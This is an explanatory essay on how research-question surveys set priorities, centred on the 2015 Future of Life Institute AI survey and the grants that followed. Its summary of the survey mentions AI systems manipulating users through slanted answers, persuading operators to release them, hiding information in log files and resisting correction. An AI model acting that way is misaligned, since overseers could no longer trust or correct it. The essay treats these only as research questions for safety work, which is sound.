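# Surveys of research questions on the risks of advanced technology, and how they set priorities

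## What a survey of research questions is, and what it could show

A survey of research questions is a document or exercise that gathers a field's open questions. Funders and researchers use these surveys to decide what to study about harms that have not happened yet, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or the loss of control over a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system. Some surveys are the work of a few authors who read the literature and asked colleagues for suggestions. Others draw on votes, questionnaires or repeated polls of dozens of specialists.

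In academic usage, a "survey" is often an overview that describes a subject's unsolved problems and cites the work on each. In everyday usage, it is a poll in which somebody asks many people the same questions and counts the answers. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* is an overview, though its title could easily suggest a poll of AI researchers. It was issued in 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Its authors collected suggestions and wrote up the topics they thought most useful. They mention expert polls only in their chapter on forecasting, as one method for predicting the progress of AI.

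### Coverage, opinion and priority

People cite lists of research questions to support three kinds of claim. A *coverage* claim is that the questions exist and are still open. An *opinion* claim is that a particular group of people, asked in a particular way, gave the questions certain ratings. A *priority* claim is that the next dollar or year of work should go to particular questions rather than to other work.

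Each claim needs a different check. To check a claim about coverage, a reader can search the literature for an answer to a question listed as open, or for a question the compilers missed. To check a claim about opinion, a reader needs to know who replied and exactly what the organisers asked them. A claim about priority is much harder to check, because it depends on what the extra money would achieve and what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

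A survey can list open questions and rate their importance correctly without showing where extra money would do the most good. Suppose a foundation with $1 million to spend reads a survey that lists two open questions: how to make a vaccine that works against any respiratory virus, and how companies that synthesise DNA could recognise a dangerous order when the customer has split it among several suppliers. Twenty specialists all rate the vaccine question as more important, and they are right. But governments and companies already spend $1 billion a year on the vaccine question, while three people in the world work on split orders. The foundation's $1 million would raise vaccine spending by 0.1%, or it could double the number of people who work on split orders, so it may well do more good if spent on the less important question.

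Specialists distinguish between importance and tractability when a questionnaire lets them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate areas of technical AI safety and security. They considered eight areas highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years.

### The factors of marginal value

A claim of priority is a claim about *marginal value*, which is the good that the next unit of money or effort would do, not the value of the whole field. The two can differ greatly. For example, research on a disease may have saved millions of lives, while the next grant for it adds almost nothing because earlier grants have already paid for the best projects.

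Since hardly anyone can estimate marginal value directly, it is common to break it into three parts. *Importance* is how much harm people would avert if researchers resolved the question and somebody used the answer. *Tractability* is how much progress a given amount of extra work or money would bring. *Neglectedness* is how little work or money the question receives now. Holden Karnofsky began to compare causes along these lines around 2013, according to *ITN framework*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism (the initials stand for the three factors). He was then at GiveWell Labs, the grant-research project that became Open Philanthropy and now has the name Coefficient Giving. The philosopher-friendly version with proper units came a little later, from Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and reached a wider public through 80,000 Hours' *A framework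 for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by a nonprofit that advises people on their careers. It runs:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase per extra dollar)

The three terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness in that order. Multiply them and the intermediate units cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. The neglectedness term is just one divided by current spending, since a dollar added to a budget of $1 million is an increase of one millionth. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, write the same thing in calculus. If V is the expected value of the world, X the progress on the problem and W the work done so far, then

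dV/dW = dV/dX × dX/(dW/W) × 1/W

This formula is an identity, so it is true of any problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* argues that the bare formula is uninformative about the prospects of further work because it makes no assumptions. All the information about those prospects comes from the numbers people put in.

Here are some invented ones, for two questions about the same kind of disaster.

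| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted by a full answer | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Current spending | $200 million | $1 million |
| Increase in resources from an extra $10,000 | 0.005% | 1% |
| Share solved by the extra $10,000 | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| Deaths averted by the extra $10,000 | 0.5 | 10 |

If question A is ten times as important as question B and equally tractable, but B is two hundred times as neglected, then money spent on B would achieve twenty times as much. A poll on importance alone would correctly rank A first, but a funder who followed that ranking would waste most of the money.

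The example also shows how quickly a priority can go out of date. Suppose that funders notice question B and raise its budget to $20 million, and that a 1% budget increase still solves 0.1% of it. An extra $10,000 then averts half a death, the same as for A, even though B's importance has not changed. A ranking by marginal value therefore holds only until other funders change their spending, while one by importance might hold for decades.

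Such a calculation is less reliable than the multiplication suggests. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds the scores. Its staff are reasonably confident in a difference between two problems only when the totals are at least four points apart, which is a factor of one hundred. They treat a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. The invented figures for A and B put them about 2.6 points apart, which would be a close call by this standard.

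Neglectedness counts in favour of a question only if returns diminish, that is, if early work solves the easy parts. MacAskill and colleagues compare logarithmic and linear returns. If progress X grows logarithmically with work W (X = a log W), tractability in the formula is the constant a, and each further dollar achieves less as W grows. If returns are linear (X = W), tractability equals W. It rises as money comes in and exactly cancels the neglectedness factor, 1/W, so a further dollar achieves as much on a crowded question as on an empty one. To avoid a measure of tractability that rises with spending, they suggest splitting progress per unit of work into two different factors. The first is the overall easiness of the problem, meaning the full solution divided by the total work it would take. The second, which they call leverage, is how much easier progress is now than on average over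 the whole job. Leverage is high when plenty of easy work remains, however many people already work on the problem.

80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns in most areas, though it says returns might increase at very small scales. It adds that neglect is a good sign only when others have neglected a problem for bad reasons. A question may be neglected because competent people looked at it and saw no way to make progress.

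How pressing a question looks also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Someone compiling a list could therefore make a favored topic look better by defining it narrowly. This is a serious problem for lists of research questions, whose entries may range from a whole discipline to a single experiment.

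The formula measures tractability against a proportional increase in resources, but specialists answering a questionnaire find it more natural to think about a sum of money, so O'Brien and colleagues gave them one. A rater estimating what another $10 million would achieve has to consider present spending, because that sum matters more to a field with little funding. Her score therefore already reflects neglectedness, and multiplying it by a separate term for neglectedness would count it twice.

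### Why the numbers have to come from judgement

People can look up figures for some problems. 80,000 Hours cites figures that attribute 8% of ill health worldwide to cancer and 2.7% to malaria, and past work on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis gives a fair idea of what more spending would achieve. For a technology that nobody has built, there are no casualty figures and no trials of a remedy. Data on both the likelihood and the magnitude of emerging risks are typically sparse, according to *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of threats to coastal ecosystems in New Zealand, so policy has to rely on expert judgement.

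Neglectedness is the easiest of the three factors to estimate, because researchers can count current budgets and staff. But 80,000 Hours warns that these counts can miss indirect effort. For instance, although few people work directly on the causes of ageing, much ordinary biomedical research contributes to the subject.

Importance is harder to rate reliably, because raters must guess how bad an unprecedented event would be and also decide what counts as bad. 80,000 Hours mainly judges importance by the interests of future generations, and says that people with other values should use a different measure. Two specialists could agree on every fact about engineered pandemics and still rate a question differently because one gives more weight to people not yet born. An average of their ratings mixes beliefs with values, and nobody can separate the two afterwards unless the organisers asked about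 each.

Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, since nobody knows how hard an unsolved research problem is. Cotton-Barratt contrasts such problems with giving a laptop to every child, which is hard but whose cost can be estimated fairly well. His *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) tries to estimate the value of extra spending despite this uncertainty. It assumes that an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is the total spent on the problem so far and k is a constant. If a solution this year instead of next is worth B, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. This has the same form as the three-factor formula, though it is derived differently, with B representing importance, 1/z neglectedness and k tractability. A sole funder could also keep the dollar for a year and earn interest at a rate i, so it should keep spending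 until kB/z falls to i. If k is one fifteenth and interest is 3%, it should stop when total spending reaches about twice the yearly benefit of a solution.

The constant k depends on guesses about the probability p that a solution arrives by the time total spending has reached some level y, and about the ratio of y to z. In the simplest case, k = p/ln(y/z). Cotton-Barratt applied a version of the model to nuclear fusion, with annual spending in place of z to allow for other funders. He supposed $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success within a hundred times the resources spent so far. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, which gives about $22 of benefit for each dollar. Even a huge error about difficulty changes the result only modestly. If fusion needed ten thousand times the resources instead, the logarithm would double and the benefit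 would drop to about $11 for each dollar.

That is reassuring, but the argument holds only if p is not tiny and an early solution is possible. Cotton-Barratt's exceptions are a perpetual motion machine, for which p is practically zero, and travel to other stars, which cannot happen soon. For many questions about future technologies, people disagree about whether they resemble fusion or the perpetual motion machine, and the logarithm does not reduce the effect of a mistake about that.

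*Expert elicitation* means collecting specialists' judgements by a fixed procedure. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* sets out a seven-step procedure and describes elicitation as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. The paper acknowledges criticism of the method's validity but still holds that it can help set research agendas. Unlike a literature review, elicitation as defined in *We're only in it for the knowledge?* gives access to what experts know but have not published, though it cannot supply observations that no expert has made.

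The designs differ in how much of this judgement they collect, and from whom. In a *compiled overview*, such as the 2015 document, a few authors gather the questions and decide which to include. In a *group proposal and vote*, invited participants submit questions, then narrow them down by voting and discussion. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) describes how this format was used in conservation, and Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) used it to cut 450 questions to 80 in *80 questions for UK biological security*. In a *rating questionnaire*, specialists score items on fixed scales, usually alone and only once. In a *Delphi study*, they answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's responses, and may revise their own.

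## The 2015 Future of Life Institute survey

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* is a compiled overview, the simplest of these designs to carry out because it needs no voters or questionnaire. It grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The caption of the group photograph names 79 people, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, economists, legal scholars, and researchers who already worked on the dangers of AI more capable than people.

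The organisers wanted participants to identify promising research directions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They scheduled a three-hour session on each of four subjects: the economic effects of AI, how and when people might build human-level AI, law and ethics, and a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. They kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission. This let people speak freely, but outsiders cannot trace which remarks ended up in the list.

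On 11 January the institute announced an open letter, as Galef reported in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, recommends more research to ensure that AI systems do what people want, and refers readers to an attached document for examples. That document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), has the same title as the letter, so people usually call it the priorities document. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, drafted the first version.

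Accounts of its origin differ slightly. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *The future of artificial intelligence* (2015) that the conference resulted in the set of priorities. He directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which supported the event. But according to a participant's note on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015), the letter was already circulating at the conference. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the version printed in *AI Magazine* that winter, credits the attendees only with "input". A few people probably arrived with a draft and revised it after hearing comments.

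The longer survey came next, but its date has to be inferred. The institute's web page for *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* is dated 25 January 2016. But GiveWell's overview for funders, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, published in August 2015, lists the survey among its sources and refers to its contents page, so the survey existed by then. The later date is probably when the page was uploaded, since the institute's page about the January 2015 conference has an October date. The survey also addresses "potential grantees", which fits the first months of 2015, when the institute was inviting applications for a share of $10 million from Musk.

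### Who contributed

The survey has no named authors, but its acknowledgements list its sources. The first is the priorities document, most of which reappears word for word. The second is a list of possible strategic research projects by Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, mostly with tools from mathematics and formal logic. The third source is MIRI's own technical agenda, and the fourth is an Oxford workshop that analysed and extended that agenda. Five people at the Future of Life Institute, including Tegmark, also sent in lists of further projects. The acknowledgements credit 29 others for feedback.

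Only four of the 17 people thanked by name for their comments on the shorter document appear anywhere in the survey's acknowledgements. The missing 13 include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Ryan Calo, who had given the conference's overview of AI and the law. The new names include Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The 13 still had some influence, because the survey reuses the text they had commented on. But the new material came from a narrower group that was much closer to MIRI.

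None of these people voted on the topics, and the authors describe no sampling, scoring or rule for deciding what to include. They write only that they chose topics "that we think will be most useful to do now". The closest thing to a poll at the conference was about when human-level AI might arrive. Most of the AI researchers there put the odds of it arriving this century above 50%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015).

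The signatures on the open letter are not a substitute for a vote on the research priorities. The letter had over 70 signatures on the day of the announcement, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), nearly 7,000 by the time *AI Magazine* printed the article by Russell and colleagues, and over 8,000 according to a copy of the article from the following February. Russell and colleagues describe them as signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here". This description is generous, because the letter offers the attached document as a source of examples, and a person can agree that AI research should make systems safer without agreeing with any particular example. The surviving copy of the attachment also dates from 23 January, so the first signatories saw an earlier text.

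GiveWell was unsure whether the signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI, but its staff saw a reason for concern either way. Either leading researchers took the problem seriously, or the people best placed to examine it had failed to engage with it. This argument is reasonable, but a signature alone is not enough to tell which possibility is true. The first would be evidence that the problem is important, while the second would mainly be evidence that it is neglected.

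### What the list contains

The survey has 27 pages before its references, compared with eight in the priorities document. Most of the difference comes from the survey's long-term chapter and from two chapters that the shorter document lacks.

| Chapter | Pages in the survey | Pages in the priorities document |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term priorities | 7 | nearly 4 |
| Long-term priorities | 12 | less than 3 |
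| Forecasting | 4 | no chapter |
| Policy and collaboration | 1 | no chapter |

The short-term chapter starts with economics, expanding four topics from the shorter document into sixteen numbered questions. These include how long workers displaced by earlier machines took to find new jobs, and whether any societies have prospered with low employment. A section on law and ethics covers liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the duties of computer scientists. The rest of the chapter is about computer science.

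The survey sorts failures of an AI system under four headings, which it uses again in the long-term chapter. *Verification* concerns whether the engineers built the system right. They try to prove a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". *Validity* concerns whether they built the right system. Even with a correct proof, the system can behave badly if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong thing to require. In an example borrowed from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. This meets the requirement, but the owner should have asked for a clean floor.

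*Security* covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and *control* covers what people can do once a faulty system is already running. The areas are ordered roughly as a series of defences, each of which matters more if the earlier ones fail. The survey makes this explicit in its long-term chapter, which suggests building "containers" for AI systems in case nobody solves validity and control. Security then has to deal with attacks by the system as well as attacks on it.

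One question under each heading gives an idea of the contents:

- Under verification, the authors ask which categories of software bug are most hazardous. They are especially worried about bugs that lie dormant in ordinary tests and appear only after a program has run at large scale for a long time.
- Under validity, they ask what an AI system should do if its goal turns out to refer to something that does not exist. Suppose its designers tell it to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls.
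- Under security, they ask when it is safe to copy and paste text from an AI system's output.
- Under control, they ask whether systems that do not pursue goals might turn into systems that do, and how quickly. A program that only answers questions looks harmless, but a very capable one might slant its answers so that its user carries out experiments it could learn from.

The priorities document has the same four headings but hardly any of this detail. Its discussion of long-term security, for instance, is only two paragraphs long. The survey adds separate sections on containment by software, containment by hardware, and ways to stop an AI system from talking its operators into releasing it. It proposes repeating the "AI box experiment", in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. It also proposes screening and monitoring the operators, using lessons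 from the safeguards on nuclear weapons.

MIRI's influence shows most clearly in a new section on whether an AI system would keep its goals as it improved itself. Three of its six numbered topics cite recent papers by Soares or his colleague Benja Fallenstein. One of these topics concerns an obstacle from mathematical logic that the shorter document mentioned only briefly. Suppose an AI system, before rewriting itself, tries to prove that the new version reasons reliably. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove this in the obvious way about another system like itself without becoming inconsistent. The survey includes the question of whether anyone can still design an agent that makes correct decisions about modifying itself.

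The forecasting chapter is also new. Its questions are mostly historical and strategic, which suggests that it draws on Muehlhauser's list. They include what kinds of problem civilisations have handled well or badly, whether most early AI scientists really believed that success was near, and how well large projects such as the wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park kept their secrets. The chapter mentions a study for the US Department of Defense that checked the accuracy of over 1,000 technological forecasts, and proposes a similar check on long-term predictions by futurists, think tanks and journals. The final page, on policy, asks which policies to reduce AI risk are worth studying and how to judge them.

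The survey also omits the shorter document's questions about the pros and cons of apprenticeships, changes to the minimum wage and a basic income. Its long-term chapter refers back to a topic "highlighted for short-term validity research", but the short-term chapter has no such topic. The most likely explanation is that the survey was based on an earlier draft of the priorities document and nobody reconciled the two texts afterwards.

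### How an unranked list sets priorities

The survey does not formally rank its questions. But a list of what is "most useful to do now" ranks everything on it above everything left off, and the layout gives more hints about priority. An applicant who wants a grant will look for the heading that fits her work. One project description in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program* cites the priorities document in making its technical case, so at least some applicants read it as a statement of what the institute wanted.

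Having its own heading makes a subject look more important. "Hardware containment" has one, with only two problems under it, while the question of how lawmakers should define meaningful human control over weapons is one of several in a numbered paragraph. A reader who skims the contents page will see hardware containment listed but not the question about weapons.

The amount of space given to each topic is another hint. The priorities document gives more room to the short term than to the long term, but the survey's long-term chapter has twelve pages and its short-term chapter has seven. The long term's share grew because the people who sent in lists had many ideas about it. Nothing in the acknowledgements suggests that anybody decided it had become more important. The same people evidently had little to add about law and ethics, since that section is almost identical in both documents.

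The number of pages the survey gives a topic is a poor guide to the importance it assigns that topic. The survey describes the ability to inspect an AI system's beliefs and goals as important, "perhaps even more so than containment per se", but it spends about three pages on containment and less than half a page on detecting an intent to deceive. Containment divides easily into small programming tasks, such as checking whether an AI system could hide information in its log files. Nobody in 2015 could write a similar list for reading a machine's intentions. A topic can therefore fill more pages because people understand it better, so its length is weak evidence that it needs more money.

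Counting the questions doesn't help either, because their scope varies widely and some appear twice. They range from the safety of terminal emulators (the programs that display a text-based command line) to the whole space of policies worth studying. The question of what happens when governments ban a technology appears in both the forecasting and policy chapters, in nearly the same words.

Dividing the research into short and long term suggests that a researcher has to choose between them. GiveWell's staff drew the opposite lesson from the survey's contents page, where many topics appear under both headings. They took this as a sign that research aimed at distant problems could also help with near ones. The two categories also carry different burdens of proof. The long-term chapter argues that the probability of building human-level AI need only be "non-negligible" to justify the research,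 just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. That seems to justify spending something. But a homeowner knows roughly what the house is worth and what the premium costs, and can compare policies. The argument includes no comparable figures for the dozens of projects that follow, so it supports all of them equally.

The survey occasionally makes remarks that bear on marginal value. It calls work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist being switched off or corrected, "tractable and useful". It also notes that little work exists on how machines might extend human concepts to radically new situations, and suggests that research there may be worthwhile for that reason. The first remark is about tractability and the second about neglectedness. The survey makes such remarks about very few topics, so readers cannot use them to compare all the topics it covers.

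### Caveats and objections

The authors expected that some questions on their list would prove less useful or timely than others and that important ones were missing. They asked applicants not to be put off if their topic was absent. They called the list an early stage and said they would try to publish updated versions, but as of July 2026, the institute's web page for *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* mentioned no later version. The drafters did revise the shorter document. For example, the version published in *AI Magazine* included a new question about whether autonomous weapons would appeal to oppressors and terrorists.

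Most objections at the time were to the agenda as a whole rather than to its choice of questions. Some people called it "anti-AI", a label that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) "vigorously contest" in a later copy of the article. They reply that AI will affect society more as it grows more capable, and that AI researchers have a duty to make sure the effect is good. This answers the charge of hostility well enough, since the shorter document opens with the hope that AI might help to end disease and poverty.

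A more serious complaint was that talk of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) draws attention away from surveillance, weapons and jobs. The institute replied in its *AI FAQ* that both the near and the long term are very important, and that work on superintelligence should start early because designing such systems safely will probably take decades of research. This reply does not address the limits on attention. Even if both matter, an extra hour spent on superintelligence could mean an hour less on surveillance. The survey does cover surveillance, weapons and jobs, but gives them far less room than the long-term questions.

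GiveWell raised a different doubt about starting early. Its staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that other people might do the most important work later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand, making early efforts redundant. But they also noted that many AI researchers in a recent poll had given a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, and that a mature research field takes a long time to build. Both points are stronger reasons to train people and start a community than to work on any particular question from a 2015 list, because the questions may change as the technology does.

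### A test of its coverage

Such a list is safest to use as a claim about coverage. In the same year, two of GiveWell's scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, named five areas of technical research they considered promising, which allows a small test of the survey's coverage. The survey includes two of these areas, methods by which machines could learn human values and ways to make a machine's decisions easier to understand. It also touches on a third, reliable performance in unfamiliar situations. It has no entry on calibration, meaning a system's ability to tell which of its predictions are likely to be wrong, and it has little on user interfaces beyond the handover between automatic and human drivers.

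Amodei also suggested that one of the most serious and least studied risks might be military. If one country expected another to gain a great advantage from AI in planning and strategy, nuclear deterrence could become unstable. The survey has questions on autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare but none on this risk. Although Steinhardt had attended the conference in Puerto Rico, GiveWell's conversations with the two advisers and a piece Steinhardt wrote that year were enough to reveal several gaps. Such gaps are understandable in a first attempt, and the authors had predicted them, but they mean that a question's absence from the list is very weak evidence that it is unimportant.

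The list is even less useful for claims about opinion, because the compilers chose whom to ask and did not record how many people favoured each question or would have removed it. Hassabis and Yudkowsky both attended the conference, and each commented on one of the two documents, but the list does not show how much they agreed about its entries.

The survey is least helpful to a funder who has to choose between projects, such as one who can pay for work on corrigible systems or on a secure software container, but not both. It presents both as worth doing, but does not estimate what each would cost, how much harm each would prevent or how many people already work on each. The space it gives each topic mainly reflects how much the contributors had to say about it.

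## How the 2015 list was turned into grants

Within days of the open letter in January 2015, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, which gave the Future of Life Institute money to spend on the questions it had gathered. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk said that leading AI researchers considered AI safety important and that he agreed with them. The institute then issued a *request for proposals*, a funder's public call for applications that states the topics and criteria. It offered about $6 million in the first round and planned to spend the other $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising.

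The institute published the priorities document with the call as a source of examples, and referred applicants to the longer survey as its most comprehensive list. The call describes Musk's programme as "announced this month", so unless someone added the reference to the survey later, the survey probably existed by the end of January. Applicants would then have had at least four weeks to read it before the first deadline on 1 March.

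### The rules of the call

Applicants had to work at universities or other nonprofit institutions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). They could ask for a project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 to pay a small team for up to three years, or a center grant of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million to set up a research center on AI policy and forecasting. For project grants, a university could take at most 15% as overhead for buildings and administration.

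The institute judged proposals on whether they were "topical" and "impactful". To be topical, a project had to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable, and as a rule of thumb any project with that focus was eligible. The institute gave priority to research that would still help if AI came to far exceed its abilities at the time, including work on near-term problems that might be a first step. Applicants did not have to choose a topic from the survey or from the examples in the call, which the institute described as "very incomplete".

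The second criterion, impact, meant expected positive impact per dollar, which is very close to marginal value. One of its eight factors was the likelihood of success times its importance, or roughly tractability times importance. A separate rule addressed neglectedness. The institute wanted to pay for research that would otherwise not happen for lack of money, and said a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the US military's research agency, DARPA.

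The institute asked reviewers to consider all three factors that the survey had left out, but for each proposal rather than each topic. This makes sense because a proposal, unlike a topic, has a budget and a team. But the criteria also included career development, public outreach and the applicant's qualifications, and the institute gave no weights, so two reviewers could follow the rules faithfully and rank the same proposals in opposite orders.

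In the call, the institute also forecast that about 50% of the money would go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics together, and 15% to education. This was the closest it came to ranking whole subjects in 2015. It said the actual split would depend on the number and quality of applications.

### From 300 applications to 37 grants

Although the subject was new and the deadline short, the institute received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals (Tegmark, 2015, *AI grant results*). On 1 July it recommended 37 teams for grants totalling about $7 million (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*).

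| Stage | Proposals | Share that passed the previous stage | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial proposal | about 300 | | about $100 million requested |
| Full proposal invited | about 75 | 25% | |
| Recommended for a grant | 37 | about 50% | about $7 million |

The grant program funded about 12% of applications but awarded only 7% of the money requested. (The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total awarded as $6.5 million, which would make the second figure 6.5%.) The average request was about $333,000 and the average award about $190,000.

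Pressure from the institute explains part of that gap. Open Philanthropy reported that the institute, on the advice of its first-round reviewers, told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, even though that was roughly the bottom of the range in the call. AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how human-level AI might arrive, received $49,310 for a year's work (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

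In the first round, reviewers of project grants saw only a summary of 300 to 500 words, a budget description of at most 200 words and the lead researcher's CV. In the second round, outside experts reviewed proposals of up to 15 pages, and a panel of scientists ranked them.

In the first round, Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued for 11 proposals to go forward, and ten did. Four of the ten eventually received grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy's staff believed, but were not certain, that none of the ten would have reached the second round without him. If they were right, four of the 37 grants depended on his presence at an early meeting.

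Four of the ten proposals won grants, compared with about half of the other finalists, and with so few proposals that difference means very little. The similar rates suggest that the first cut did not separate strong proposals from weak ones very sharply, and that other rejected proposals might have done just as well with an advocate. Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence was probably beneficial. That is reasonable, but the grants show only that the panel liked the longer versions, not that the research turned out well.

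### Which headings drew money

The table below uses the institute's published descriptions to sort the projects under the survey's headings, according to each project's main aim.

| Heading in the survey | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 4 | Proofs that a program reasons correctly about probabilities; safety checks for AI in cars and aircraft |
| Validity | 13 | Learning what people want from their imperfect choices; acting cautiously in unfamiliar situations |
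| Security | 1 | Tools to find weaknesses in systems that learn from data |
| Control | 4 | Agents that do not resist correction; AI systems that police other AI systems |
| Law and ethics | 3 | Liability for autonomous systems; human control of weapons |
| Economics | 2 | Tax policy in an automated economy; trading programs and financial crises |
| Forecasting | 4 | Past jumps in technology; whether complexity theory limits superhuman AI |
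| Policy | 1 | A strategic research center led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford |
| None | 5 | Four grants for conferences and education; incentives in systems of many AIs |

Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, three projects that aimed to build ethical rules into machines count here as validity because they are engineering projects. Moving them to law and ethics would leave ten grants for validity and six for law and ethics. No plausible re-sorting would change the main result that validity drew far more grants than any other heading and security drew almost none.

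The grants were divided much as forecast in January, except for education. The center received $1.5 million, about 21% of the total, compared with a forecast of 20% for policy. The four conference and education grants came to $448,807, or about 6%, compared with a forecast of 15%. That left about $5 million for 32 research projects, or roughly $160,000 each. If the 22 projects in the first four rows received the average amount, computer science got about $3.5 million, or about half of the total, as forecast. This estimate is rough because grants varied considerably in size.

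The most striking gap is containment, which fills about three pages of the survey, but no grant went to a project mainly about it. The one security project, led by Benjamin Rubinstein, was about attackers who manipulate the data a learning system uses. No research project was mainly about privacy either, although one used privacy-preserving algorithms.

At least one grant went to calibration, a topic that the survey had missed. Fuxin Li received it to work out when an image-recognition network is likely to be wrong, so that a robot would not act on a bad prediction. Another grant went to a team that rejected an approach on the list. The survey, following MIRI, treats self-improving AI partly as a problem of mathematical proof. Bas Steunebrink's team in Switzerland argued that proofs about such systems rest on unrealistic assumptions and run into paradoxes. They proposed instead to let a system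 make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supported. Both grants are good evidence that the reviewers did not simply fund what was on the list.

The headings that received no grants are much harder to interpret. Nobody may have applied to work on containment, which would mean that the survey failed to interest researchers in the topic. Or twenty teams may have applied and the reviewers thought all the proposals were weak, which would mean that the survey did interest researchers but the reviewers disagreed with it. The institute kept rejected proposals confidential, which is normal and fair to applicants, but it also published no count of applications by topic.

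The small size of the grants may also have affected which topics were funded. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks and was already transforming AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because some strong teams from leading institutions had withdrawn between rounds. Several applicants told its staff that they were considering withdrawing because a long proposal seemed like too much work for a small grant, though none of them did.

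### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Musk's contribution was capped, and Open Philanthropy's staff thought it unlikely that anyone would raise the cap. Around May, they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. In late June, they attended the panel's final meeting and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

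A less obvious reason was that the institute had to pay out Musk's money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. Most applicants asked for equal amounts each year. If $300,000 of the first year's money goes to one-year projects, no other project is likely to need an extra $300,000 in the second and third years, and $600,000 stays unspent. The institute could therefore spend its full budget only if it turned down nearly every short project. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, also helped applicants spread shorter projects over a longer period so that Musk's money could fund them.

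The institute's staff described the call as the first formal one in its field and worried that talented applicants would lose interest in AI safety if they were rejected. They also thought it was too early to know which research directions would matter, so they welcomed a wide range of approaches. This policy is reasonable for a young field, but a funder who follows it has little use for even a good ranking of research questions.

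### What the 2017 update found

By April 2017 the projects had been running for about a year and a half. Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 had been "below the bar" for a grant when it decided to contribute. The extra $1.2 million paid for roughly these eight, so its marginal value depends on how they turned out. Judging from their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

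This is encouraging but weak evidence, because grantees wrote the reports and one year is a short time for research. Open Philanthropy also gave no comparable figure for the 29 projects above the bar, so it is unclear whether the marginal projects did worse than the rest. Some of the eight might have received money anyway if the institute had cut the other grants.

The update also sorts many of the grants by how useful they seemed and whether they would have happened anyway:

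- Four projects seemed especially likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition.
- Six were about policy or strategy. Some of these would probably have happened anyway, and Open Philanthropy thought it unlikely that it would have wanted to pay for them.
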